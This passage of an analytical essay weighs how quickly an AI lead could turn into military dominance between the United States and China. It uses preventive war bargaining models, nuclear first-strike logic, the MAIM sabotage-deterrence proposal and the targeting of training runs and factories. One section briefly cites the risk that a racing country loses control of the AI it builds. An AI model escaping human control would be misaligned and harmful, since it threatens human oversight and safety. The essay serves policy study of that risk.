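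Winter-Levy considers fast progress the most serious challenge to his view. He expects dangerous periods whenever a leader turns AI into a military advantage faster than its rival adapts. A rival would see thousands of new satellites, but it might not notice that software had suddenly become much better at finding its missile trucks in images the leader already collected. A software lead is therefore most likely to surprise a rival in locating weapons and attacking computer networks, while building missile defences would give the rival years of warning.

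On this evidence, a lead of a few months is very unlikely to let either the United States or China disarm the other. A lead of several years, combined with robot-built arsenals, might make that possible if the rival responded slowly.

### How complete the attack would have to be

Strategists disagree about how much a country would gain from being able to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says most academics think an attack that leaves 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would still be a disaster for the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, because losing two cities is seen as very different from losing twenty. On that view, the country leading in AI could gain a real advantage well before it could destroy every weapon, because its threats would become more believable.

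Missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reportedly travel thousands of miles to its target. A country could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory in advance. Both methods are slower and less certain than a missile, but the country leading in AI would need ways to stop them too.

Finally, a leader would have to trust an untested plan. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would believe it and risk American cities on it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when no other country had nuclear weapons. A president facing a rival that might still have 100 warheads would have much stronger reasons to hold back.

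## How delays affect the stability of near-parity

If a country leading in AI needs two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, as Pimpale estimates, its rival has that long to respond. The rival could use the time to preserve near-parity by building decoys and quieter submarines, or, fearing the loss of its deterrent, it could start a war while it still has one.

### How delays keep rivals level

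While the leader is building factories, the follower can copy the model that will run them. China's larger industrial base could then offset a small American lead in models, if building things takes much longer than copying software.

Delays also give a rival more to observe. A laboratory can train a model in secret, and the data centre that runs it looks no different from outside. But thousands of robots or interceptors need factories and power stations, which satellites can photograph. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Governments can more easily negotiate limits on things both sides can count. American and Soviet negotiators limited missile launchers during the Cold War partly because satellites could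 see them.

Gradual changes in power also tend to alarm governments less. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Japan and Germany, whose economies rose quickly relative to America's in the 1980s. Neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them security threats. Iran's economy has not been rising, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would protect it from an American invasion for the first time. On this reasoning, a country that slowly gets richer by using AI should worry its rivals less than one that orders its robot factories to make interceptors. However, Japan and Germany were American allies, which probably mattered at least as much as the speed of their growth.

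### How delays can bring on a war

A slow buildout also gives the follower time to see dominance coming and prevent it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Taylor was probably too sweeping, but Germany in 1914 is a plausible case. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so that it would get the blame. Russia's rearmament was slow and easy to observe, and its main programme was due to finish around 1917, which gave German generals a date by which they thought they had to act.

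Factories, chip plants and power stations are also targets. A plant that takes five years to build is a fixed target throughout its construction. *AI Sovereignty* describes a contest in which each country builds up its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while trying to deprive its rival of them. The newest AI computers need liquid cooling and far more electricity than older ones, so an attacker could stop them by cutting off either one. An attacker gains most by hitting the inputs that take longest to replace. Iran has already attacked data centres with drones.

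A long industrial contest is expensive too. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A follower that had to spend an extra 10 percent of its output every year to keep up would spend the equivalent of two years' output over twenty years. Its leaders might think a short war would be cheaper, and they could easily underestimate how long it would last.

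The follower also has to decide when the evidence is good enough to intervene. Early intervention works better in Sytsma's model, but early on the follower can't be sure that the leader is pulling away. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest danger lies in this ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Sarah Kreps, one of the contributors, argues that faster development could improve stability. Long delays make things worse if the main danger is ambiguity, because they prolong it, but they help if the main danger is haste.

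### When a shift in power leads to war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a deal they both prefer to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a state with an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour. If the two states divide what they disagree over roughly in proportion to their strength, both do better than they would by fighting.

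Fearon explains why they might fight anyway. A rising state can promise to be moderate, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. This can happen even when both sides understand each other's intentions.

Powell turned this into a general condition. Bargaining fails when power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together would save by avoiding war. If leaders care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition is:

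*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*

Here *Δ* is the change in the chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a change of more than about 11 percentage points in one period is enough.

Suppose a follower in AI has more weapons than the leader and a 70 percent chance of winning a war today. The leader's AI-run factories will cut that chance to 40 percent, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If the follower fights now, it can expect 63 percent of the prize, which is 70 percent of the nine tenths that survive. After the shift, the leader could expect 54 percent by fighting and would accept no less in a settlement, so the follower could get at most 46 percent.

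If the whole shift takes one year, the follower does better by fighting, even if the leader offers it everything for that year, because it knows its share will then fall to 46 percent. In Powell's formula, the shift is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, well above the 0.1 that war would destroy. If the same shift takes ten years, the follower loses only three points by waiting another year. That loss is worth 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027, less than war would destroy, so under the formula the follower has no reason to fight.

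However, Krainin (2015) found that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. The year-by-year test misses this because a patient government also compares fighting now with its position ten years from now. The table shows the most that peace could be worth to the follower over the long run, if the leader gave up everything until the shift was complete. The result depends on how much less the follower values a gain that comes a year later.

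| Time the shift takes | Fighting now | Peace, if each year's wait costs 5% | Peace, if each year's wait costs 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 63% | 49% | 48% |
| Ten years | 63% | 68% | 60% |

When the shift takes one year, the follower fights whether it is more or less patient. When it takes ten, only the more patient follower fights. Even then, keeping the peace with the less patient one requires enormous concessions, which a real leader would be unlikely to make for ten years. Slow conversion makes war less likely in this example but doesn't rule it out.

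The calculation also treats the shift as certain. Even the more patient follower would value peace over ten years at about 70 percent, and would no longer want to fight, if it thought it had a 50 percent chance of catching up and keeping its 70 percent. Slow conversion is therefore much safer when catching up is possible. A leader that blocks every route to catching up, for example by cutting off chips and keeping its models secret, removes one of the follower's best reasons to wait.

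Fearon suggests that a rising state may have reason to give away some sources of its future power, because this makes its promises easier to believe. A leader in AI could let its rival buy chips or use its best models. This would reduce the danger of preventive war but also the lead, so a government that wants dominance is unlikely to do it.

### Nuclear weapons, first strikes and Taiwan

Under Powell's formula, no shift in the chance of winning is large enough to make fighting worthwhile if war would destroy half the prize or more, because that chance can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably destroy at least that much. According to the theory, the two countries therefore have little reason to start a full-scale preventive war as long as both have second-strike forces.

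But the formula assumes that war would be as destructive after the shift as before it. A leader that learned how to disarm its rival could later win with much less destruction. Suppose war today would destroy half the prize, so the follower can expect 35 percent of it by fighting, and that the leader will eventually be able to take the whole prize without losses. For the less patient follower in the table, peace is worth at most 5 percent of the prize if the leader is a year away from that ability, and at most 40 percent if it is ten years away. The follower would fight in the first case but could still be persuaded to wait in the second.

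Smaller attacks destroy much less, so they are easier to justify. Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can prompt a limited preventive strike. Between nuclear powers, the more realistic danger is that one side sabotages a data centre or blockades a port, the other responds, and they keep retaliating until neither can easily stop.

The advantage of striking first can have a similar effect to a shift in power, because a state that decides not to attack gives its rival the chance to do so. Suppose each country's chance of winning is 10 points higher if it attacks first and 10 points lower if it is attacked. If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, the 20-point difference is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the total, more than the 0.1 lost to war, so neither side can trust a deal. Data centres and power grids that are easy to disable could create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that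 a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself, since Europe's powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, but he thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle.

Powell also considers deals over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. A government may fight to keep one if giving it up would greatly strengthen the other side. Taiwan could be such a case, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Dan Wang is more sceptical, writing in the letter the Lowy Institute quotes that nobody can seize chip plants by force and that Beijing had wanted Taiwan for about seventy years before people talked about AI. He may be right about Beijing's motives, but a government that could not capture the plants might still want to deny them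 to its rival.

### Disagreement about who is ahead

Two countries can also go to war because they disagree about who is likely to win. Before their 1904 war, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. The two estimates add up to far more than 100 percent. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to what Japan knew and Russia did not. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. It could not convince the Russians of this by telling them, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

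A country with a secret AI advantage would have the same problem. If it had found flaws in its rival's military networks, it could not prove this without showing the rival what to repair. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its systems were already compromised, and so refuse concessions it would have made if it had known.

Fast conversion makes such mistakes more likely, because power would depend on software that outsiders can't inspect. When conversion is slow, each side can at least count the other's factories and missiles, though it would still have to guess how well the software in them worked. For example, a satellite photograph can show how many drones a rival has, but not how well they recognize targets.

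### Two countries that lead in different things

Colin Kahl, who was in charge of policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that the United States and China are competing in several contests, including those over the best models, computing power, the world's technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He thinks a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which Kahl wrote earlier with Mitre, counted at least five races, including those to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

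Kahl estimates that Chinese companies control only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing, but he considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for drafting text, summarizing documents or writing routine code. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl expects these sales to help Chinese companies spread cheaper technology abroad and put AI into machines, while American firms keep their lead in advanced services. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" form of AI bipolarity in which neither country wins outright.

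This arrangement could be fairly stable. If America's strength is in models and China's is in factories, neither is about to dominate the other, and each has something the other wants. But if American leaders think models will decide a war and Chinese leaders think factories will, both could expect to win, as Russia mistakenly did against Japan in 1904.

Kahl's argument also depends on it being slow and difficult to turn a lead in AI models into a lead in manufacturing. If AI could design and run a new industrial base within a year or two, a large lead in models and computing would start to produce a lead in manufacturing too. China would then have good reason to act before it lost its industrial advantage.

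### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) as a way to prevent either country from dominating. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every state would expect this and so hold back. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, according to IAPS.

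*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics of the plan by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, governments will be tempted to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful question is how to make the threat stabilizing. In Powell's terms, the threat replaces a promise that the leader can't credibly make. If the follower can prevent the shift in power, it doesn't have to trust the leader to be moderate later.

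*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM the follower would have to act before any attack, based on what its spies believed about an AI system. It might therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss the dangerous one.

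Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would go through with attacking a rival's AI projects. Many officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either side going to war over activity that looks harmless, citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* among others. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

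### Training runs and factories as targets

A large training run takes weeks or months and depends on a few big sites, so a hacker might disrupt it without killing anyone or revealing who was responsible. But developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can usually restart from the last good one after an attack. Corrupting the training so subtly that nobody noticed for months would do more damage, but it is much harder.

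The attacker would also have to succeed repeatedly. If it can ruin four training runs out of five, and the leader starts a new one every three months, the chance that at least one run escapes sabotage within a year is 59 percent. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave few obvious sites to attack.

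Delaying American models by three months would currently erase the American lead. Whether causing that delay is worth the risk to a follower depends on how quickly a lead turns into economic and military dominance. If that takes years, a follower three months behind loses little by not attacking the training run. If it takes weeks, the follower has a strong reason to attack but very little time to find the right target.

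A physical buildout gives the attacker years to watch, make threats and negotiate. The two sides could also agree on clearer limits, such as a maximum number of interceptors in orbit. But industry is spread over thousands of sites and can grow back. If it doubles every year, destroying a tenth of it sets it back only about eight weeks, and destroying half sets it back a year.

The attacker would do better to target plants that are few and slow to replace, such as those that make chips or large power transformers. Losing a handful of them could delay the rest of industry for much longer than their share of output suggests. But such an attack would probably kill people, and nobody would mistake it for an accident.

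Covert sabotage is better suited to training runs than to a slow buildout, because sabotaging a run is cheaper and easier to deny, but it delays the leader only briefly. An open threat of sabotage, meant to deter a rival, is more useful against a slow buildout, where the evidence is clearer and the damage lasts longer. Carrying out that threat would mean risking a large war, and the leader may well doubt that the follower is willing to do so.

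Some critics would reduce the danger without threatening preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They don't present this as a way to win the race or to slow it down.

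Resilience should help with both of the problems Powell describes. A country with spare transformers and scattered data centres has less to fear from a first strike, and one that can counter new weapons loses less power when its rival gets them. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, because data centres that can survive sabotage would also make a bid for dominance harder to stop.

### The pressure to cut corners

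Rendall and colleagues say that a country racing to superintelligence might be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They think losing control could threaten human survival. They quote Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

Long conversion lags weaken the case for cutting tests short. If a model needs years to change the balance of power, a country can spend a few extra months testing it and lose very little, but if a lead of weeks could be decisive, every test seems to put that lead at risk. Leaders act on how fast they believe conversion will be, so a mistaken belief in fast conversion could cause a reckless race even if the real lags were long.

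Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war before America reached superintelligence. They also doubt that the present American government would use its lead to make AI safer. They do not think China is racing to superintelligence yet, but it might start if it became convinced that the United States was. As a first step, they favour joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if broader agreements fail.

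### Four combinations of speed

The table combines fast and slow conversion with fast and slow catch-up. "Fast" means weeks or months, and "slow" means years. Today the United States and China are closest to the third row, since Chinese developers match American models within months and putting AI to use in industry and weapons mostly takes years. Code-breaking and cyber operations are closer to the first row, so both rows may apply to the two countries at once.

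| Conversion and catch-up | Likely outcome | Main danger | Signs to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast conversion, fast catch-up | The lead changes hands often and neither side keeps an advantage for long | A surprise attack during a brief lead, or a mistaken launch by a nervous rival | Armed forces field new software within weeks; governments shorten the time they allow for launch decisions |
| Fast conversion, slow catch-up | The leader may become dominant if it can also overcome its rival's nuclear forces | Sabotage or a preventive attack just before the leader pulls away | Laboratories keep their best models private; AI speeds up its own development; industry starts to double within months |
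| Slow conversion, fast catch-up | Near-parity continues, and factories and wide adoption matter more than the best model | A long and costly arms race in which each side misjudges the other's strength | The gap in models stays at a few months while the gap in factories, robots or electricity grows |
| Slow conversion, slow catch-up | The leader gains over many years | The follower attacks chip plants or power stations, or starts a war, before it becomes too weak | Tighter controls on chips and research; large missile defences under construction; the follower prepares a blockade or puts more nuclear forces on alert |
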